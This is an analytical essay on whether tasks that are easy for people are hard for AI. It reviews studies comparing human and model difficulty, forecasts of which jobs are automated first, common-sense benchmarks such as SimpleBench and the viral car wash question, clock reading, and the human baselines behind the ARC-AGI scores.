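Allen Newell (1983), one of the founders of AI, called the general rule a myth five years before *Mind Children* appeared. In a history of the field's disputes, he traced the myth to a split between two groups of researchers from about 1955 to 1965. One group wrote programs that manipulated symbols, and worked on games, theorems and puzzles. The other preferred systems with continuous quantities, often modelled on the brain, and worked on recognising letters, speech and pictures. The symbol group, which became the AI community, thought recognition had little intellectual depth. Newell wrote that "just because of that" a myth grew up that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate, while the abilities people share with other animals were very hard. According to the myth, recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving was an add-on.

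Newell gave no evidence that the myth was false, and as a pioneer of problem-solving programs he had a stake in the question. More usefully, he remarked that each group had chosen the task that its own kind of system handled most easily. If so, how hard a task is depends on the kind of machine attempting it. The split also affected which work AI researchers saw. In 1971 the field's international conference decided to stop accepting papers on pure pattern recognition, so for years afterwards much of the work on recognition was done outside AI, the field whose record the paradox describes. Neural networks, which the second group favoured, now perform best at recognising pictures and at a good deal of mathematics.

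### Measuring both kinds of difficulty

Nobody has yet plotted how hard a representative sample of all tasks is for people and for machines, but several groups have measured both on narrower collections. They mostly report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the tasks have the same order of difficulty for people and machines, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

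When tasks differ a lot, those that are harder for people tend to be harder for models too. *HUME* (2025) compared people with language models on tasks such as judging whether texts are similar, and found a correlation of 0.52 across 19 combinations of task and language. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models that handle both pictures and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks included vocabulary, arithmetic and stories about other people's beliefs. Tasks that were harder for the children were generally harder for the models, and the match was closer for more capable models. It was still clearly weaker than the match between two random halves of the children, mainly because the models were very good at vocabulary but did about as well as guessing at mentally rotating shapes. Six tasks are also very few to base a correlation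 on.

The relationship between human and model difficulty is weaker among questions of the same type. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared human measures of difficulty with the questions that language models got wrong. Most sets of questions showed little or no positive correlation, and the correlation was sometimes negative on MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested people and models on understanding deliberately confusing computer programs. The order of difficulty for models trained to reason step by step correlated with the human order at 0.30 to 0.47, but correlations for the other models were near zero. Even when the overall relationship is positive, the details can reverse. In Tan and colleagues' study, children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while the models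 did better with the solid ones.

Another way to measure a task's difficulty is by how long it takes a person. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses a "time horizon", which is the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that in software, tasks that take people longer are reliably harder for models. For the models of March 2025, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, science questions and mathematics contests, but 40 to 100 times shorter when the model had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser. So human time may be a good guide to which of two programming tasks is harder for a model, but it is a poor guide when comparing a programming task with clicking through a website. METR's main analysis also excluded benchmarks where human time was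 only weakly related to success, which favours finding that tasks that take people longer are harder for models.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the test that Narayanan described. The researchers took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's job descriptions and wrote up to two realistic examples of each. 41 language models attempted the examples, and people with experience of the work judged the results. The judges would have accepted 60% of the answers without edits. That rate was about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long, and in about half of the job categories length made no statistically significant difference. By this measure, tasks that demand more of people are also slightly harder for machines, which is the reverse of what Pinker's slogan implies.

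The sample leaves out purely physical tasks, which is a serious gap because those are the tasks most likely to be easy for people and hard for machines. They dropped out when the researchers used GPT-4 to pick tasks where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. Time is also a crude measure of difficulty, since copying out a long list takes hours but isn't hard.

Widening the sample would not fully solve the problem, because there is no natural list of all tasks. Adding folding shirts, opening jars and climbing stairs would lower the correlation, while adding sorting names, checking spelling and counting votes would raise it. In the formula above, changing only the mix of tasks moves the result from 0.75 to −0.75. A single correlation between human and machine difficulty therefore means little unless someone first decides which tasks count and why, for instance by weighting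 tasks by the hours people spend on them.

### An index of exposed jobs

Schaal's ratings cover physical jobs as well as office work. Language models gave the ratings without attempting any of the tasks. Each occupation's exposure index averages its tasks' scores on all four measures, with double weight for the tasks most central to the job. Management, science and technical occupations scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. Among individual occupations, online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked near the top, while riggers, power-line repairers and quarry workers who split rock ranked at the bottom. Better-paid jobs tended to score higher.

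Schaal called these results consistent with the paradox and noted that they closely match Erdil's predictions. That is weak support, because the theory shaped even the examples in the prompt. The prompt gave plumbing repairs as an example of the lowest score for the brain's advantage, and debugging software as an example of the highest score for data. Schaal acknowledged that such examples may have influenced the ratings. The index also correlates at 0.72 with an earlier one, in which GPT-4 and human raters judged where language models would save time. This shows that two sets of judgements agree, but neither index tested machines on the tasks themselves.

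The index is therefore a detailed set of predictions rather than a test. Current results could hardly refute it, because Schaal told the models to disregard the limits of present technology. Some results only appear to contradict it. Mertens and colleagues found the highest success rate of any job category, 69%, in installation, maintenance and repair, which is close to the bottom of Schaal's ranking, but they tested only the written parts of those jobs, such as reports and instructions, while Schaal's raters also considered the physical work.

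### How have the forecasts done?

For decades, vision was a standard example of an easy skill that machines could not master. Erdil points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not mark out each cat in a photograph as well as a person does until the 2010s. The breakthrough in object recognition around 2012 refuted any prediction, based on the paradox, that vision would stay out of reach. The paradox still described the order of past progress, since recognition came well after chess. Narayanan noted that people have since stopped using vision as an example. If people drop each example as soon as machines master it, the remaining examples will always be things machines can't do, and the paradox will always seem to hold.

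Erdil's article of December 2024 offers a better test because it named occupations in advance. He expected machines to take over these kinds of work relatively early, at least in part:

- the abstract side of mathematics and scientific research, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that needs no physical skill, such as novels and music
- much of the senior management work that people can do remotely

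He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but he did not include them because their jobs need little dexterity. He gave no dates, so his prediction can be right or wrong only about the order in which jobs are automated.

AI has improved very quickly at mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4, a set of 50 exceptionally difficult problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5%. Epoch AI later reported scores of 13% for GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported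 in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The first and last of these scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. Two of those are public, so Astra's score of 97.6% is 40 of the 41 private problems. The errors explain little of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to solve as written, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only two or three of the other 31, or less than 10%.

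There was also a conflict of interest, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private problems in Tier 4. This access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld, but that comparison doesn't cover Astra.

Solving problems with known answers is only part of a mathematician's job. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 unsolved conjectures and a budget of $300 for each. Astra scored 3%, or about two conjectures. These problems are hard for both people and machines, so they belong to the group that Narayanan thinks researchers overlook. But solving two problems that mathematicians had failed to solve supports Erdil's forecast more than it counts against it.

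Software engineering has also gone the way he expected. The leading models' time horizon on METR's software and research tasks rose from around 100 minutes in early 2025 to 16 hours or more, by METR's estimate, for the strongest model it had tested by May 2026. That does not mean software engineers' jobs have disappeared. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon is based on how long tasks take someone new to a project, such as a recent hire, and that an experienced employee can do much more in the same time. Art and management have no comparable measure, and Narayanan's doubts about reasoning in open domains apply especially to management.

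No robot yet works independently as a plumber, a car mechanic or a surgeon. Driving is one physical skill for which METR could estimate a trend. Tesla's self-driving software was taking about 20 months to double the distance or time between failures, while the time horizon for software tasks was doubling about every four months. The order Erdil gave has therefore held so far, though less than two years have passed.

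He deserves some credit for this list, but it gives only limited support to his evolutionary theory. By December 2024 language models were already improving quickly at mathematics and programming, so anyone who extended the trend would have produced much the same list. Someone who thought progress depended on data and checkable answers would also have put mathematics and software ahead of plumbing.

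### Which version survives?

The reversed rule, that machines do better at tasks people find harder, has very little support. Most of the measured correlations between human and machine difficulty lie between zero and about 0.5, and the few negative ones are among exam questions, where one wouldn't expect Moravec's paradox. A strong reversal appears only in lists of examples chosen for being surprising.

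A weak positive correlation between what is hard for humans and what is hard for AI fits the evidence better, and it is closer to what the more careful writers believed. Erdil wrote that human difficulty "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for AI systems. He also rejected the view that the two are unrelated, because he thinks brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways. In his view, this similarity would produce a correlation, but much of it is hidden because natural selection improved some human abilities more than others. The studies of text and pictures are compatible with his view, but they didn't include physical work, so they can't confirm it there.

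Claims about particular skills are also defensible if they include a date. Machines played chess at grandmaster level before they could reliably move the pieces, and in 2026 they can solve research-level mathematics problems but can't repair a sink. METR calls this profile "jagged", meaning that a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that seem easier. But a list of such gaps is not a law that predicts the next one, and vision was on the list until about 2012. A child's ease with a task is therefore very weak evidence about whether a machine can do it, so researchers have to test the machine on that task.

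## Do language models still fail everyday questions?

Researchers mostly test language models' common sense with short written questions that an adult can answer without specialist knowledge. As of 2026, the best models score about as well as people on one of the best-known of these tests, but they still make mistakes that seem strange for systems that can solve research-level mathematics. How much those mistakes reveal depends heavily on how the researchers chose the questions and which people they compared the models with.

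### Sentence pairs and filtered questions

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. One well-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The grammar is identical, so a reader has to know that an object must be smaller than whatever it goes into. A program that ignores the last word gives the same answer both times, so it scores 50% on individual sentences but never gets a whole pair right.

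Larger tests followed. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) describes several of them. WinoGrande has about 44,000 problems of the trophy-and-suitcase kind. CommonsenseQA has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, such as where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day (at a waterfall). HellaSwag gives a passage from a video caption or a how-to article and several possible endings, only one of which is plausible. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) points out that language models have since come close to human scores on most tests like these.

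WinoGrande and HellaSwag used the language models of the time to filter out questions that were too easy for a machine. This removes questions that a program could answer from word associations alone, but it can also create an artificial gap between people and machines. Suppose that people answer 95% of 1,000 questions correctly, a model answers 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the benchmark keeps only the 100 questions that the model got wrong, the model scores 0% on them and people still score about 95%, so the gap grows from 5 points to about 95. A second model that is no better overall, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, would score about 90% on the same 100 questions, and the gap would seem to close without any real progress.

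Researchers do filter test questions, though less heavily than this. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station or lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. Each request also contains numbers that invite a calculation. A strong model attempted every draft. If it spotted the impossibility, another model rewrote the request to hide the problem better, and the researchers kept versions that produced failures. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models they then tested, identifying the problem and refusing in 54.8% of cases.

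That score shows that even strong models often fail on such requests, but not how often people send them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common those weaknesses are. They also give no human scores, so we don't know how many people would miss a well-hidden impossibility.

Models look much better on material that wasn't designed to defeat them. Leelawat and Griffin adapted a detective board game in which players receive evidence in stages and explain their conclusions in their own words. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%, although they did worse on longer cases. Solving a mystery requires a lot of everyday knowledge about people and objects, so this result is hard to reconcile with a general lack of common sense.

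### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench is a set of trick questions and problems about space, time and social situations. One published example gives the number of ice cubes that someone drops into a frying pan each minute, then asks how many whole cubes are left while an egg is frying. The answer is zero because the ice melts, though the question looks like a problem about averages. According to Epoch AI's page *SimpleBench*, the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs through all the questions. Guessing would score about 17%.

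When the benchmark appeared in 2024, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in late 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9% and overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 79.6%, according to Doroshenko in a newsletter that tracks leaderboards. The human baseline is 83.7%.

It is less certain whether a model has passed that baseline. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a web browser company, lists the leaderboard scores as of 8 September 2026 but marks them as unverified. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 86.6%, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had 83.6%, and a version of it, GPT-6 Astra Pro, had 86.5%. The introduction on the benchmark's own site, SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, still names Claude Fable as the top model and puts people ahead of every model tested.

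The human baseline is too imprecise to settle the matter anyway. It comes from nine people, all native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics. According to Tabbit, each of them answered 25 questions, which makes 225 answers in total. If those answers were independent, the standard error would be:

√(0.837 × 0.163 ÷ 225) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

The 95% range is then roughly 79% to 89%, which includes every leading score from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Fable 5.1. The true uncertainty is larger, because answers from the same person are not independent and nine volunteers may not resemble the general public. A sample of nine was large enough to rank people above o1-preview in 2024, when the model trailed them by 42 points, but it is too small to rank people against models that differ from them by three points, or about six questions.

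The small sample also makes the questions hard to check. With 225 answers to 213 questions, each question was answered by about one person on average. If that person got it wrong, nobody can tell whether the question was hard, badly worded or read carelessly.

The standard prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning that always picks the "most realistic" answer. This hint is useful on a test where the tempting answer usually ignores something physical or social, and people who ask a chatbot for advice don't normally include it. The test's developers also publish some of the questions, which may have entered training data since. Both would raise the models' scores, so 86.6% probably overstates how well Fable 5.1 would do on new questions of the same kind without the hint. However, the developers intended the questions to be difficult for the models of the time, which made the original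 gap look larger than it would have on a random sample of everyday questions.

### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026 a much simpler question spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

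Opper, which sells access to many AI models through a single service, asked 53 models the question and made them choose between the two answers. Wunderlich reported in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 chose "drive" on a single run. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right at least once, and the remaining 33 were never right.

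A single answer was a poor guide to a model's reliability. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, got the question right the first time by arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten repeats it made much the same argument but wrongly concluded that the user should walk. GLM-4.7 answered incorrectly the first time but correctly in six of ten repeats. Ten runs is still a small sample, because a model that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right (0.9^10).

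Opper also had the company Rapidata ask about 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% of them chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better over ten runs, and GPT-5, with seven out of ten, did about equally well. With so many people, the sampling error is under one percentage point, but the figure depends on how carefully they read. If everyone who read the question got it right and everyone else picked one of the two answers at random, half of the random answers would be wrong, so the 28.5% of wrong answers would mean that 57% of the sample hadn't read the question. That seems too high, so the short distance probably misled some people as well. In either case, the result contradicts Wunderlich's own claim that any human instinctively knows the answer.

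Others have found the same failure. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times, with the car wash 100 metres away, and never got the right answer. In *The Carwash Test*, the blogger chorrocks tried nine AI systems, and roughly half failed. Newer models are still divided. In *I want to wash my car*, a June 2026 poll of four models on Opper's site, GPT-5.5 recommended walking as practical and environmentally friendly, while Claude Opus 4.8 answered that the car had to be at the car wash. Those two models split the same way in a second poll by Opper.

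In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, two researchers each gave a reason not to read much into these results. Chris Hay said that the models that fail are typically small or have extended reasoning switched off. Opper's results only partly fit this, because the lightweight Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was always right and Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right in only two of ten runs. Marina Danilevsky said that the question no longer works as a test because models have learned it from Reddit. GPT-5.5's answers suggest that this isn't true of every model, but her point weakens the evidence from models that now get it right, since they may have learned this one answer without getting better at similar questions.

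### Removing the hidden requirement

A model can also say "drive" because it treats driving as the safe answer to any question of this kind. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Model Says Walk*, using the same idea as the Winograd pairs. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, they don't need the car there, so walking is right. A model should change its answer to "walk" if it considers whether the car is needed rather than saying "drive" out of habit.

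Their benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs. In one of them the only edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version and the right answer changed between the two. They then put both versions to ten models, seven times each. The score is the share of cases where the model chose the more demanding action (such as driving) when it was necessary, minus the share where it chose that action when it wasn't. These are some of the results, with a program that always answers "drive" added for comparison:

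| | Chose it when necessary | Chose it when unnecessary | Difference, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 86.7 points |
| Always "drive" | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

An ordinary benchmark would report only the first column, where Claude Opus 4.6 scores perfectly and beats the human raters. On the paired score, nine of the ten models fall below the raters, though the best of them do so by only a little, and the 95% ranges of four models include the raters' score. The human figure is also too high, because the researchers discarded the questions on which the raters disagreed. Only the strongest models, then, come close to people on this test.

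The models did worst on questions where an object has to be present, like the car at the car wash. They chose the right action 73% of the time on these, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the average model said "drive" only 46% of the time. This is a new question, not the viral one, so the weakness goes beyond a single puzzle.

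Li and colleagues also looked at how the distance affects the answer. For seven models whose internal probabilities are open to inspection, they calculated:

s = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive s means that "walk" is more likely. They varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. If the models applied the requirement that the car be at the car wash as people do, s would stay below zero at every distance to the car wash. Instead, it fell gradually with distance for both trips, in curves of nearly the same shape. The need for the car lowered the whole curve by between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. Six of the seven models, including the one with the shift of 10.1, still favoured walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only at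 some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, handled the requirement the same way but was right at every distance because its preference for walking was weak from the start. Its s was only 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, and a shift of about 2.5 lowers that to −1.6, which makes "drive" about five times as likely as "walk". In all seven models, the need for the car was one influence that a short distance could outweigh, when it should have decided the answer.

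### Twenty kinds of mistake

Tang's BrainBench, from March 2026, covers a wider range of errors. It has 100 questions in 20 categories, five in each, and Tang put them to four Claude models and four GPT models. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did best, with 80.3%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini did worst, with 39.7% each. These are some of the categories:

| Category | The mistake | Average score |
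|---|---|---|
| Implicit physical constraint | Walking to return a rental car because the agency is just across the street | 40.0% |
| Wrong vantage point | Choosing a place from which the object isn't visible | 40.0% |
| Default assumption | Taking it for granted that a surgeon is a man | 51.7% |
| Social intent | Taking a request or a sarcastic remark literally | 56.7% |
| Broken device | Searching online for help when the internet connection is down | 60.8% |
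| Counting | Doing the obvious sum when it is the wrong one | 81.7% |
| Growth | Underestimating how fast something grows when it keeps doubling | 95.0% |

The averages understate how well current models do, because they include the two GPT-4o models from 2024, which both scored zero in the first category. The other six models average about 53% there, which is still low and agrees with what Li and colleagues found about objects that have to be present. However, the two studies are not fully independent, since both started from the car wash question. Tang also took the categories from known AI failures, including Opper's test, so a high error rate in some of them is not surprising.

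Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but had no human baseline, and some of the expected answers are debatable. One question is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. The expected answer is to sail, because the boat has to be there. But a boat that needs repairs may not be safe to sail, and in another BrainBench category models are penalised for recommending the use of something broken. No model answered three of the 100 questions correctly in any run. Tang treats these as blind spots that all the models share, but without human answers, the problem could equally be that the expected answers are debatable.

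The categories are also too small for fine comparisons. Tang reports ten runs, but the total of 300 answers per model for 100 questions corresponds to three. Each model therefore gave only 15 answers per category. On questions where a key word is easy to misread, extended reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 20 points, which Tang describes as overthinking. That is a difference of three answers out of 15 and could easily be chance. Over the whole test, extended reasoning raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by about 3 points each.

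### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

A model might fail the car wash question because it never learned in training that a car must be present to be washed. It might also be able to state that fact but not use it, or use it only on some runs. These problems call for different remedies, and a low score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

The models' explanations are evidence that they did not fail for lack of knowledge. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving would make sense only if the user needed to take the car through the wash, but then answered "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 told the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it, although the car was at home. GLM-4.7 Flash answered correctly in four of ten runs, and in one of those four it wrote that walking would mean pushing or carrying the car. All three models produced the relevant fact, or something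 very close to it, but their answers did not reliably follow from it.

Wu and colleagues tested this more systematically. They took the SaliTrap answers in which a model had mentioned the problem but carried out the request anyway, and asked the same models about the underlying fact alone, without the numbers and the task. All four models they tried then got more than 90% of these cases right. They concluded that the original wording suppresses knowledge the models have. The evidence supports this for these cases, but they included only answers that already showed some awareness of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 gave such answers to 13.2% of all prompts and failed to avoid the trap in 55.5%, so most of its failures went untested, and some of them may come from missing knowledge.

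Inconsistency is easier to measure. On BrainBench, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right answer 74.3% of the time but was right on every run for only 58% of the questions. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning were 80.3% and 74%. More runs would lower the share of questions that each model gets right every time. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, its chance of being right on every run is 51% over three runs but only 11% over ten. SimpleBench's averages don't show this inconsistency, because a model that always gets the same 80% of questions right has the same score as one that gets every question right on four runs out of five.

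If models fail mainly because they don't apply what they know, better instructions should help, and sometimes they help a lot. When Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action, its success on the car wash question rose from 0% to 85%. Giving it details about the car and where it was parked raised its success to only 30%. But the improvement from better instructions can be fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 100 trials when given the same kind of instruction alone. When the instruction was placed inside the longer prompts that a commercial product would use, success fell to between 0% and 30%.

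Some of the improvement may not reflect better judgement. Wu and colleagues found that telling models to check whether a request is feasible raised their SaliTrap scores substantially. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Li and colleagues tried three sets of instructions on four models, using paired questions on which objecting to everything fails. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, of about 4 points. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first barely changed its score on the original questions, and it chose the more demanding action about 5 points more often when that action was unnecessary.

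## Can AI see and explore as people do?

When a model is given a question about car washes or frying pans, the person who wrote it has already picked out and named the relevant objects. People usually pick out the relevant objects themselves by looking at a scene, and they learn how unfamiliar things behave by trying them out. In early 2026, the best models still read clocks far less reliably than people. By September, one of them could work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than a typical person, but its score depended heavily on how much the test software let it remember.

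### How a picture becomes tokens

Language models work on tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. To give a model a picture, most designs cut the picture into small squares, and a neural network called an image encoder turns each square into a list of numbers. The model then treats each list much as it treats a word. Suppose that the squares are 16 pixels on a side, and that the software first shrinks a photograph from 3,200 pixels square to 800 to save computation:

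(800 ÷ 16)² = 50² = 2,500 tokens

Shrinking the photograph removes fine detail. If it shows a small wall clock whose minute hand was 80 pixels long, the hand is now 20 pixels long. It makes a full turn in 60 minutes, so its tip moves:

20 × 2π ÷ 60 = 2.1 pixels a minute

At that size, a slightly blurred edge can shift the reading by a minute or two. But if a clock fills the photograph, its minute hand might be 320 pixels long after shrinking, and the tip would move about 34 pixels, or two whole squares, each minute. A model that misreads that clock does so despite having enough detail to tell the time.

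Training is a plausible cause of such mistakes. Many image encoders learn by matching pictures to captions, and a caption such as "a clock on a kitchen wall" fits the picture at any hour. An encoder can therefore match captions very well while keeping little information about the angle of the hands. The language model can then make mistakes too, because it has to tell the hands apart and combine what they show. If it mixes them up, it reads three o'clock as a quarter past twelve.

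### Reading a clock

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes models that are strong on many visual tests but weak on some that look easier. The best systems match or exceed the human baseline on ImageNet, which tests whether they can name what is in a photograph. They match or come close to it on MMMU, a set of questions in many academic subjects that combine pictures with text. But on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the top model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Google's Gemini Deep Think had already reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

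A twelve-hour dial can show 720 different times to the minute, so a model that gets half of them right is clearly reading the clocks rather than guessing. But it makes about five times as many errors as people do. People misread about one clock in ten, which suggests that some of the clocks are hard to read.

GPT-6 Astra and several other strong models came out after the survey, so the gap may be smaller now. Clock reading should also be easy to improve if a company wants to. A program can draw millions of clocks and label each with the correct time, which provides the examples and checkable answers that machine learning needs. A high score after such practice would show that the model can read clocks, but not that it had improved at judging angles and positions in general.

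Poor vision doesn't explain all of the difficulty models have with space. Models did badly on Tang's text-only vantage-point questions and on the mental rotation task in Tan and colleagues' comparison with children. Better vision would not help with the first task and might not help much with the second.

Video generators, however, provide some evidence that a network can learn a good deal about how objects behave by watching them. Stanford HAI reports that in a test of more than 18,000 generated videos, Google DeepMind's Veo 3 simulated buoyancy and solved mazes without training on either task. Still, a system may be able to make a convincing video of a floating object but not answer a question about one, or the reverse.

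### What "100%" means for people

Clock reading is a convention that most people learn in childhood. François Chollet, an AI researcher, co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to study something else, which is how efficiently people and machines learn what they have never seen before. In its first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill that a person can, just as efficiently.)

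Models now score close to the maximum on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table of scores, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second. The table lists people at 100% on ARC-AGI-2, which makes models look as though they are still slightly behind.

That 100% is not anyone's score. As *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains, it means that at least two people solved each puzzle, at least in part, within two attempts. Nine or ten people tried each one on average. The 120 puzzles on which the leaderboard ranks models each had about 4.8 successful solvers, so a typical participant's success rate was between:

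4.8 ÷ 10 = 48% and 4.8 ÷ 9 = 53%

By that measure GPT-5.2 had already caught up with the average participant at 52.9%. The rule of two solvers also lets some very hard puzzles through by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least two out of nine will happen to solve it is:

1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ = 26%

The figure of about 50% may understate what people can do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn more by skipping hard ones. The 100% figure supports the claim that at least some people can solve each puzzle, but it is a poor guide to what an ordinary person would score. The post's author also predicted that no system would ever exceed 95%, but GPT-6.2 has since done so.

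### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player knows which actions are available but not what they do or what the goal is. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover this by making moves and watching what changes. Each game has several levels, and later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the rules.

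The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a actions, then:

score for the level = (h ÷ a)²

A model that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Because the ratio of human to model actions is squared, a model that tries everything until something works scores poorly. Only actions that change the game count, so a model loses no points however long it thinks between moves.

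The human baseline was originally the second-best of about ten first-time players. ARC Prize announced in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it would use the median player instead, because a lucky early choice could otherwise set the standard for a whole level. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level no longer ruins the score for an otherwise excellent game. Together these changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

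The foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, giving them one attempt at each game they saw. "100% solvable by humans" again means that at least two people beat each game. ARC Prize published every attempt at the 25 public games, and these add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

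The median also covers only the players who completed the level, so a score of 100% means finishing every level about as efficiently as the people who succeeded. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but this one is consistent with the foundation's own records.

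### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at launch, 0.37%, and that Grok-4.20 scored zero. An April revision of the benchmark's technical paper put the best launch score at 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Slow play alone doesn't explain such low scores. The foundation planned to stop a model once it had used five times as many actions as people, and under that limit any level a model finished would have earned at least (1/5)², or 4%. So the models tested in March were finishing hardly any levels.

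Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5%, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The foundation published another score for the model, 99.9%, on the same day.

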